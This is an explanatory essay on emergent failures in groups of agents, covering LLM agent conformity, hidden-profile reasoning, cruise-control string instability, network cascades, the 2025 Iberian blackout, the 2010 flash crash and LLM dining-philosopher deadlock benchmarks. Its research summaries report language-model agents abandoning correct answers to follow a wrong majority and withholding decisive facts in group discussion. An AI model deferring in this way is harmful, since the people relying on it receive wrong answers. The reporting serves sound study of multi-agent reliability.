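Every game starts with the agents' memories empty. In an infinitely large group, chance averages out, so the group always settles on the same word. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead the group to settle on the other word. If 24 agents with no preference each pick one of the two words, the share picking a given word typically varies by about 10 percentage points from game to game. With 10,000 agents, it varies by about half a point.

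A small test can therefore mispredict a large deployment even when the agents are identical. Someone testing GPT-4o only at the smallest size would see a preference of about 63 to 37 and might expect the same mixture at scale. The direction of the preference can also change with group size, as Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. No single test size is reliable for every case, because the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

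A group's past also affects where it settles. Large groups of GPT-4o agents never reach agreement on "White" from empty memories, but a group that already agreed on it would stay there, because that agreement is also a stable fixed point. The same kind of lock-in kept ants on the longer bridge. For Llama, agreement on "White" is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to end it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found similar lock-in when agents could see everyone else's opinion. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, they described an agent's choice with the formula

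P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that the agent supports the first opinion. The group's current balance, m, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means everyone supports the first opinion. The parameter β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own bias.

With β = 2 and h = 0.25, an agent facing an evenly split group picks its favoured opinion 73 percent of the time. But if a large group starts almost unanimous for the other opinion, the formula predicts that about 90 percent will still support that opinion once the group settles. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where such a majority can last. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment". Many of their pairs concern disputed political questions, where the term means only that the group has gone against the opinion its agents favour individually.

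Real agents may also deal with a limited set of contacts, while in the naming game anyone can meet anyone. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how likely agents running on a small Mistral model were to share a political post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the probability was at most 1 percent. When the same fraction had shared it but the agent had 100 contacts, the probability was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, while those that included it closely matched simulations with 1,000 agents. Single-agent tests can therefore predict a group's behaviour if they recreate what an agent will see in that group.

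### Decisive facts that never reach the group

In the cascade model, people see one another's choices but not the private signals behind them. If they could see all the signals, they would eventually settle on the right answer. Talking can therefore help agents avoid the error only if they share information the others lack.

Psychologists test this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, while the facts known only to individual members point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something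 the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in which groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Groups running on the best model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly by majority vote about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on the other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the tasks themselves were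 easy.

Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time with two options. The shared facts misled them, and the discussion didn't correct the error because an agent either never mentioned its decisive fact or didn't insist on it once the others agreed.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in 15 models from other developers. Groups of these models were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts, and larger groups did worse. People have this problem too. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5 to 38.5 percent after discussion, while people given all the facts reached 60.4 percent. The models could use a fact once a group member mentioned it, but they rarely considered what others might know but had not said. A simple structured procedure for exchanging information improved the results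 substantially.

### Why trusting others less is no cure

An obvious remedy for copying is to make each agent more sceptical, and Anthropic's second test shows when this helps. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude, fell to 62 percent.

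The listener needs to distrust one source that disagrees with the others, but the group in a hidden-profile task needs to believe one member who disagrees. Anthropic concludes that simply raising or lowering trust would fix one failure and worsen the other.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this trade-off in 23 open-weight models of moderate size. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that several other models all preferred a different answer. When the others were wrong, the models gave up 22.8 percent of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71.0 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts. Such deference would make more sense if the others had reached their answers independently, but copies of one model are not independent,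 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Of several prompts tested to make the models hold firm, every one that significantly helped them keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. The strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of correct MMLU answers that the models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected by 15.3 points.

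Step-by-step reasoning was the one exception. In MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, it gave them evidence that didn't depend on the group, improving their resistance to wrong answers by 7.2 points and their acceptance of right ones by 9.6. On SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it brought the same trade-off as the other methods.

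## Disturbances that grow as they spread

In an information cascade, each agent repeats the choice it saw, but drivers can amplify a disturbance as they pass it on. When one car slows a little, the car behind may slow a little more, and so on until traffic many cars back stops.

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues produced such a jam on purpose in 2008. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, about ten metres per car, and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junctions or obstacles. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars briefly stopped. Cars left the front of the jam while others joined at the back, so the jam travelled backwards round the ring, about as fast as jams do on motorways. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) gives detailed data on the process,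 in which the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes. Below a certain density of cars, such differences in speed die away.

### Following well and passing on trouble

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed based on its measured distance from the car ahead. Engineers call a controller *locally stable* if a car following a steady leader returns to the right distance after a disturbance, and *string stable* if disturbances don't grow as they pass from car to car. A controller can be locally stable without being string stable.

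One of the simplest rules that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, analyse shows how:

acceleration = (V − v) / τ

Here v is the car's speed, and V is the speed at which it would cover the gap ahead in T seconds. The response time τ is roughly how long the car takes to correct most of the difference between v and V. The rule is locally stable for any positive T and τ, but string stable only if T is at least twice τ.

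Suppose that τ is 1 second and T is 1.4 seconds. Behind a steady leader, the car settles at the right distance. But if the leader's speed rises and falls about every 14 seconds, the rhythm that this rule amplifies most, the follower's swings are about 1.05 times as large. Nobody in the car would notice the extra 5 percent. After 50 cars, however, the factor is

1.05^50 ≈ 11

A dip of 2 km/h has grown to about 23 km/h. If each car had multiplied the dip by 0.95 instead, it would have shrunk to 0.15 km/h. The fly textbook's price grew in the same way, except that it was multiplied at each round of pricing rather than at each car.

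### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Real controllers also react to the leader's speed, which should help. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a formula to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest following-distance settings, and found all seven models string unstable at both.

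The result can be checked for one of them, a full-size sedan, with a general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give:

b² − c² ≥ 2a

The three numbers measure how much the car's acceleration changes with the gap (a), its own speed (b) and the leader's speed (c). At the sedan's shortest following distance, the fitted values are a = 0.052, b = −0.381 and c = 0.338. The left side is then 0.031 and the right side 0.104, so the car fails by a wide margin even without counting its sensor delay of almost a second, which makes the result worse. It passes the test for local stability, which requires only that a is positive and b is negative.

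Gunter and colleagues then lined up seven of these sedans behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. In a simulation based on the earlier two-car tests, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so those tests revealed the instability but led to an underestimate of its effect on the group.

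Later tests have mostly found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues review trials with five cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary that found it, and a drive of almost 500 km on public roads in which groups of more than three or four ACC cars became too unstable. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, warn that current systems may not keep even a short line of cars stable. Longer time gaps between cars generally improve stability.

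It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human drivers. In the Swedish and Hungarian data, *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) found commercial ACC string unstable, while 87.5 percent of its estimates for manual driving were on the stable side. But human drivers produced the jam on the ring, and Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do. The answer probably depends on traffic density and how closely people choose to follow.

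This is a clearer case of emergent failure than the booksellers' programs. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers prioritizing comfort and smooth driving, which makes the cars slow to respond. That is a reasonable choice for one car, and a fresh copy of the same controller would behave identically. Often the cars lack the information they need to stay stable as a group. Four cars that were string unstable with ordinary ACC became stable when they could exchange data by radio. Even a single suitably controlled car can damp a wave.

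### When one neighbour is enough

Speed changes by degrees, but many agents either act or don't. Watts (2002) studied a network of such agents in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. One randomly chosen agent starts on. Each of the others switches on when at least a set fraction of its neighbours are on, and then stays on. A *global cascade* occurs when the switching spreads to a substantial share of the network, however large the network is.

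Global cascades become possible when

Σ_k k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

The terms are as follows:

- k is an agent's number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all its possible values.
- p_k is the fraction of agents that have k neighbours.
- ρ_k is the probability that an agent with k neighbours is *vulnerable*, meaning that a single active neighbour is enough to switch it on. This requires a threshold of no more than 1/k.
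- z is the average number of neighbours.

We can derive the condition by following a single link. Well-connected agents sit at the end of more links, so the probability that a link leads to an agent with k neighbours is k p_k / z. That agent switches on with probability ρ_k and then has k − 1 other links along which to pass the change. Multiplying these three terms and summing over k gives R, the average number of new active links that each active link produces. The cascade can grow if R is above 1. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition from whether a tiny active fraction of the network grows or shrinks.

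Suppose that every agent has a threshold of 0.18. An agent with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one neighbour in five is 20 percent. An agent with six is not, because one in six is under 17 percent. If the links are random, R changes with the average number of neighbours like this:

| Average number of neighbours (z) | R | What a small disturbance can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Dies out for lack of links |
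| 2 | 1.71 | Can spread globally |
| 3 | 1.94 | Can spread globally |
| 5 | 1.33 | Can spread globally |
| 6 | 0.91 | Usually stops at agents that need more than one active neighbour |
| 8 | 0.34 | Stops almost at once |

Adding links between agents at first gives a disturbance more ways to spread. Beyond a certain point, extra links protect the group, because each agent has so many undisturbed neighbours that a single disturbed one can't disturb it.

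Networks near the upper boundary are the easiest to mistake for safe. Almost every disturbance there dies out quickly, but one that reaches a connected path of vulnerable agents can activate enough of the network to tip the others too. In one of Watts's simulations, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one of 1,000 random shocks caused a global cascade, and it spread to the entire network. The shock itself was no different from the other 999. A test with a few hundred shocks would probably have produced no global cascade.

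The formula gives an R of only about 0.85 for that simulation, so no global cascade should have occurred. But the formula is exact only for infinitely large networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found global cascades in networks of 10,000 agents, well inside the region the formula classes as safe. Staying just below the threshold therefore does not reliably protect a real group.

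Differences among agents can make cascades more or less likely. Cascades occur in a wider range of networks when agents' thresholds vary, because some agents tip very easily. Variation in the number of neighbours means random shocks cause fewer cascades, because the easily tipped agents tend to have few links through which to tip others. But it also makes a shock to one of the best-connected agents more dangerous.

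The protection from extra links also depends on agents responding to the fraction of their contacts that are affected. Baumann and Starnini's language-model agents responded to the number of contacts as well as the fraction, so adding contacts may protect groups of such agents less than it does in Watts's model.

### False alarms in a school of fish

A school of fish must spread alarms to escape predators, but if it spreads every alarm, it will keep fleeing from nothing. Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues studied this problem in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups* (2015), using golden shiners, small freshwater fish that swim in tight schools. A shiner darts away for no visible reason about once every 3.3 hours on average, so a school of 150 has a false alarm roughly every 80 seconds.

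The researchers analysed 138 of these false alarms. After a spontaneous startle, every later response must come from watching other fish, whereas several fish may see a real predator for themselves, which makes it impossible to tell who is copying whom. Some waves of escape died out at once, while others spread widely through the school at about twice the top speed of any fish.

The shiners responded to a spontaneous startle just as they did to one the researchers provoked with a sudden mechanical stimulus. They apparently can't tell a false alarm from a real one, and taking time to check could be fatal. If missing an attack were a thousand times as harmful as fleeing needlessly, a fish would do best to flee whenever the chance of a real attack was above about one in a thousand, and a fish that followed this rule well would nearly always be fleeing from a false alarm.

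The school still doesn't flee from every startle, because calm neighbours hold a fish back. A shiner was most likely to respond if the startled fish was close and looked large compared with the other fish in view. In the formula that Rosenthal and colleagues fitted, the odds of a response fall by about 12 percent for each place the startled fish drops in a ranking of the visible fish by apparent size. This dependence on the other fish in view resembles Watts's fractional threshold. As in Watts's model, the fish that were easiest to influence had relatively few neighbours. They had strong connections to those neighbours, and they also had the most influence on others.

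A school of fish can become more sensitive without its members changing how they react. Sosna (2019) reports in *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups* that a sense of danger makes individual fish more likely to start an alarm. But the school's overall responsiveness changes mainly because the fish rearrange themselves, which alters who can influence whom. Measuring one fish's reaction to a startled neighbour would miss most of that change.

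### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the investigation by a European panel of 49 experts. Two engineers from grid operators that the blackout hadn't directly affected led the panel. The panel called the event the first of its kind because the cascade began with too much voltage.

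To keep the voltage within limits, a grid has to balance *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines that carry little current supply it, so generators and other equipment must absorb the excess.

The panel's findings give this sequence:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, two episodes of power swings passed through the grid. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage.
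2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a *fixed power factor*, which ties the reactive power a plant absorbs to its output. A plant that halves its output also halves its absorption, even if the voltage is already too high.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself from the high voltage and took 355 MW of generation with it.
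4. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz. Within two seconds, 928 MW more had gone in several provinces.
5. At 12:33:19, the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later its last link to France disconnected and the system collapsed.

Disconnecting protects a generator's equipment from damage. But each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those still connected and pushed the next ones past their limits. Small rooftop solar systems also shut down as the failure spread. Households then drew more power from the local grid, and the resulting shifts in flow left some transmission lines even more lightly loaded.

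The remedies were too slow or addressed a different problem. Spain's operators had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings had made the voltage too low. Automatic systems also cut off customers to save the grid, as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers doesn't fix excess voltage.

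Whether this was an emergent failure depends on which parts followed their requirements. The record is mixed:

| Part of the system | What it did | Did it meet its requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at a fixed power factor | Absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | Yes, under the Spanish rules of the time |
| Any generator that disconnected above its required limit of 435 or 440 kV | Protected its equipment | Yes |
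| Some generators with protection limits set too low | Disconnected too early | No |
| Several large conventional generators | Met their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time | No, unless they had an exemption |
| Automatic disconnection of customers | Started as designed | Yes |

The rules left hardly any safety margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at the time of the first disconnection near Badajoz, although the loss of generation may already have affected the reading. A generator with the right settings might also have disconnected at that voltage.

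Nobody knows how many of the disconnections were premature. The panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the later ones, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, recommended a review of protection settings to prevent further "incorrect" disconnections. The operator had an interest in blaming the generators, but the panel later confirmed that some of their settings were wrong.

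The blackout therefore only partly fits the definition of an emergent failure. This kind of cascade can happen without a faulty generator, because generators with correct settings also raise the voltage for others when they disconnect. Replacing any one generator with a correct one would probably not have prevented the blackout. But several units failed to meet their requirements at once, and correcting all of them might have stopped the cascade or kept it small. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented it.

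### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can also harm one another by protecting themselves. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint reconstruction of the events that September.

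At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous about Greek debt, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The investor had set its selling program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

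Tying sales to volume is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These programs keep their holdings small, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The contracts were circulating among programs that quickly resold them, while the price fell another 1.7 percent.

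At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the large sell program kept running for several more minutes. The pause seems to have given buyers time to return and to have broken the fast loop among the programs. Exchanges have since used such circuit breakers more widely.

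Individual shares kept falling for a while. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply, in case the data were wrong. This was prudent for each firm, but every program that stopped left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as each generator in Spain left less equipment to hold the voltage down. Some trades were then made at placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

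The causes remain in dispute. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the large order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and that the investor sold more than half of it while prices were recovering. Both points are compatible with the regulators' account, because a small disturbance can have a large effect in a system that amplifies it. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the few remaining buyers.

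A second dispute, over the role of Navinder Sarao, affects whether the case belongs here. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the next year. If his orders were essential to the crash, it was partly an attack. However, his program had stopped about five minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest price, and the loop between the sell program and the high-frequency traders doesn't depend on him. His orders may have helped make the market fragile, but they are a poor explanation for the speed of the final fall.

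### Errors in chains of language-model agents

Agents built on language models often work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Errors can build up along such a chain even if nothing amplifies them. If each agent makes an uncorrected mistake one time in a hundred, a chain of 50 produces a flawless result only about 61 percent of the time. Errors grow as they do in a line of cars only if each one causes, on average, more than one new error further along.

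Hammond and colleagues measured the gradual kind of loss by having a language model rewrite news articles eight times, each time working from the previous version. The share of factual questions that the text still answered correctly fell from 96 percent to under 60 percent. On average, each rewrite lost about 6 percent of what the previous one had kept, which would have looked acceptable in a single rewrite.

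The arrangement of the agents affects how far an error spreads. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) deliberately introduced errors into the work of one agent in a small group and compared three arrangements: a one-way chain, a group of equals, and a hierarchy in which two agents worked under a third and could also talk to each other. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in the hierarchy and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two. Because one agent was faulty by design, the experiment measures how well groups contain errors, not how errors arise among sound agents.

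*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared several multi-agent arrangements with a single agent doing the same work. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The separate agents never exchanged messages, so their errors can't have grown by passing from one agent to the next. The errors probably reached the final answer because no other agent had a chance to catch them. A coordinator can catch errors, but if it runs on the same model and has the same misleading context, it may accept an error as readily as the agent that made it.

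## Deadlock between agents that wait for each other

A group can also fail by halting. In a *deadlock*, every agent waits for something that another waiting agent holds, so none can continue.

The standard example is the dining philosophers, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating, and each needs two forks to eat. They all follow the same rule. Each philosopher takes the left fork, then the right one, eats, and puts both back. If a fork is missing, the philosopher waits for it.

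This rule works for a philosopher alone at the table, and for neighbours who get hungry at different times. But if all five get hungry at the same moment, each takes the fork on the left and finds the one on the right gone. No one can eat with one fork, and no one will put a fork down before eating, so they all wait forever. Dijkstra used the philosophers to represent computer programs that share equipment such as a printer, which can block each other in the same way.

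### Four conditions, and what it takes to remove one

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. A designer can therefore prevent deadlock by removing any one of them, but each removal has a drawback.

| Condition | At the table | How to remove it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one philosopher can use a fork at a time | Let agents share | Impossible for some resources, such as a file that a program is changing |
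| Hold and wait | Philosophers keep one fork while waiting for the other | Take both forks at once or neither | Resources may sit unused for long periods |
| No preemption | Nobody can make a philosopher give up a fork | Anyone who can't get the second fork puts down the first | Practical only if an agent can save its work and resume it later |
| Circular wait | Each philosopher waits for the next, all the way round | Number the forks and always take the lower number first | Everyone must keep to the same order |

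The last and least obvious method is *resource ordering*. The forks are numbered 1 to 5 around the table, and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four philosophers still start with the left fork, but the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, has to start with fork 1, on the right. Anyone waiting for a fork can then hold only a lower-numbered one, so the numbers rise along any chain of waiting philosophers. The chain therefore can't close into a circle, and the philosopher at its end is free to eat.

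IBM used this method in OS/360, a 1960s operating system that assigned storage, devices and data to each job step in a fixed order. This prevented deadlocks between steps during assignment, but programs could still end up waiting for each other in a circle because of requests they made later. Fixed rules of this kind remain the usual approach. A University of Virginia course text contrasts them with the banker's algorithm, which checks before each grant that every task could still finish. Its author knows of no modern program that uses that algorithm.

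Chance is a weaker remedy than order. If each philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to take first, all five choose the same side with probability

2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16

In every other case, at least two neighbours reach for the same fork, which leaves another fork on the table, so no circle of waiting forms. This is far safer than the left-first rule, under which a simultaneous start always ends in deadlock. But the risk returns each time all five get hungry together. After ten such occasions, the chance that the group has deadlocked is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48 percent.

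### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how language-model agents handle the dining philosophers problem. Five agents running on the same model played for up to 30 steps. At each step, every agent chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held, or wait. An agent with two forks at the end of a step ate, and both forks then went back on the table. Each agent saw only its own meals and the state of its own two forks. The default prompt explained deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share the meals fairly, but it didn't include a strategy for doing so.

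The researchers compared five models with a baseline that picked legal actions at random. They ran 20 or 30 episodes for each:

| Agents | Deadlock when all act at once | 95% interval | Meals per step | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.44 | 25% |
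| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 | 0% |

Random agents rarely deadlock because they rarely all do the same thing. The language-model agents all begin with two free forks, and copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same situation. The samples are too small to rank the models precisely. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in five of 20 episodes and the random agents in four of 30, so the difference could be luck. Gemini clearly deadlocked more often than the random agents. Deadlock rates also don't measure how much the agents ate, and groups running on Claude and Grok ate about one and a half times as many meals per step as the random groups.

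The benchmark counts an episode as a deadlock as soon as agents hold every fork and nobody has two, even though any agent could still release its fork at the next step. The rates therefore measure how often groups get into this position, not how often they would stay there. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also counted episodes that ran out of time as deadlocks. They can't have counted all of these, because the random agents averaged fewer than two meals per episode under turn-taking and still had a deadlock rate of zero. They apparently counted only those without any progress.

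Such timeouts explain the odd results for Claude and Grok under turn-taking. In failed episodes, Claude's agents spent about 36 percent of their actions waiting, compared with 11 percent for Gemini's agents in successful episodes. Claude's agents held single forks and never released them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that both models wait by default when they take turns.

They also argue, too strongly, that taking turns removes the symmetry by itself, so that any reasonable strategy leads to a meal. If five agents pick up their left forks one after another, each ends up holding one fork and the group is stuck. The first four see two free forks when they choose, so only the last can notice that a fork is missing and hold back.

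### What changed the result when the model stayed the same

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often, and changed one thing at a time. All agents acted simultaneously.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
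| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Symmetry-breaking prompt | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Resource-ordering prompt | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

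The three changes that eliminated deadlock in these runs all use *symmetry breaking*, which means making identical agents act differently. The prompt called "symmetry breaking" relies on chance. It worked by telling agents to occasionally wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork, but it was slow.

The resource-ordering prompt numbers the agents instead of the forks. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left. At a round table, a deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side, so this rule is as safe as numbering the forks. All 20 episodes produced the same number of meals, which suggests that the agents followed the rule exactly. The rule was the fastest method for five agents, but it shared the meals less evenly than any other condition in the benchmark. An agent can go hungry without a deadlock if its neighbours always get the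 forks first.

Agents can negotiate by sending messages. A single round probably fails because all agents write at once, before reading one another's plans, so they can all announce the same move just as they can all make the same grab. With more rounds, agents can revise their plans in response. After three rounds, they did what they had announced 76 percent of the time, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model.

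Asking agents to predict their neighbours' actions worked almost as well. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe this prompt as an instruction to reason, without a rule for coordinating, but it also tells agents to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at the same time, which is a good part of the solution.

The effect of group size is the hardest to explain. The researchers point out that a group of ten has many more possible positions, only one of which is deadlocked. But doubling a group roughly squares the chance that all its members reach the same way, so a 90 percent chance for five agents would still be 81 percent for ten. The drop would be bigger for groups that get stuck only after several attempts, but a fall to 10 percent suggests that the agents also behaved differently in the larger group. Adding agents isn't a dependable fix, because a strict left-first rule deadlocks a group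 of any size when its members act simultaneously.

These tests used one model and mostly 20 episodes each, and seeing no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. A follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), ran 30 five-agent episodes on each of several newer models, with agents acting one after another in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. The agents had different tools than in the earlier tests and only five rounds, so the figures don't show whether models have improved. They do confirm that taking turns isn't enough to prevent deadlock. A low deadlock rate doesn't prove success, because agents can avoid deadlock without ever eating.

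*DPBench* concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The experiments with Gemini show that the protocol can decide the outcome for a given model. But rates ranged from 25 to 90 percent across models under the same protocol, so the choice of model also matters.

### How honeybees settle a tie

A swarm of honeybees can deadlock when choosing where to live. In spring, several thousand bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that has found a good site performs a waggle dance, which sends other scouts to inspect it. The swarm decides once enough scouts support one site. If two sites are equally good, half of the scouts may support each one, leaving neither with enough support. The swarm may then never take off or may struggle to stay together in flight.

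Scouts can end one another's dances with a *stop signal*, a short vibration that a bee delivers by butting the dancer with her head. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied who sends these signals to whom. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest holes and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked every scout with pink or yellow paint, depending on which box she visited.

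While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once a swarm had chosen, this preference disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from scouts from the other box and 210 from scouts from their own. These signals ended all dancing and helped gather the scouts for the flight.

Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, give the equations for any number of sites. For two equally good sites they reduce to

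da/dt = γu − αa + ρua − σab

db/dt = γu − αb + ρub − σab

Here a and b are the fractions of scouts committed to each site, and u = 1 − a − b is the uncommitted fraction. The other letters are rates:

- γ (discovery) is the rate at which uncommitted scouts find a site by themselves and commit to it.
- α (abandonment) is the rate at which committed scouts lose interest without any signal.
- ρ (recruitment) is the rate at which dancers win over uncommitted scouts. It multiplies ua or ub because recruitment needs one scout of each kind.
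- σ (inhibition) is the rate at which stop signals from one side make scouts on the other side uncommitted again.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a small lead:

d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b)

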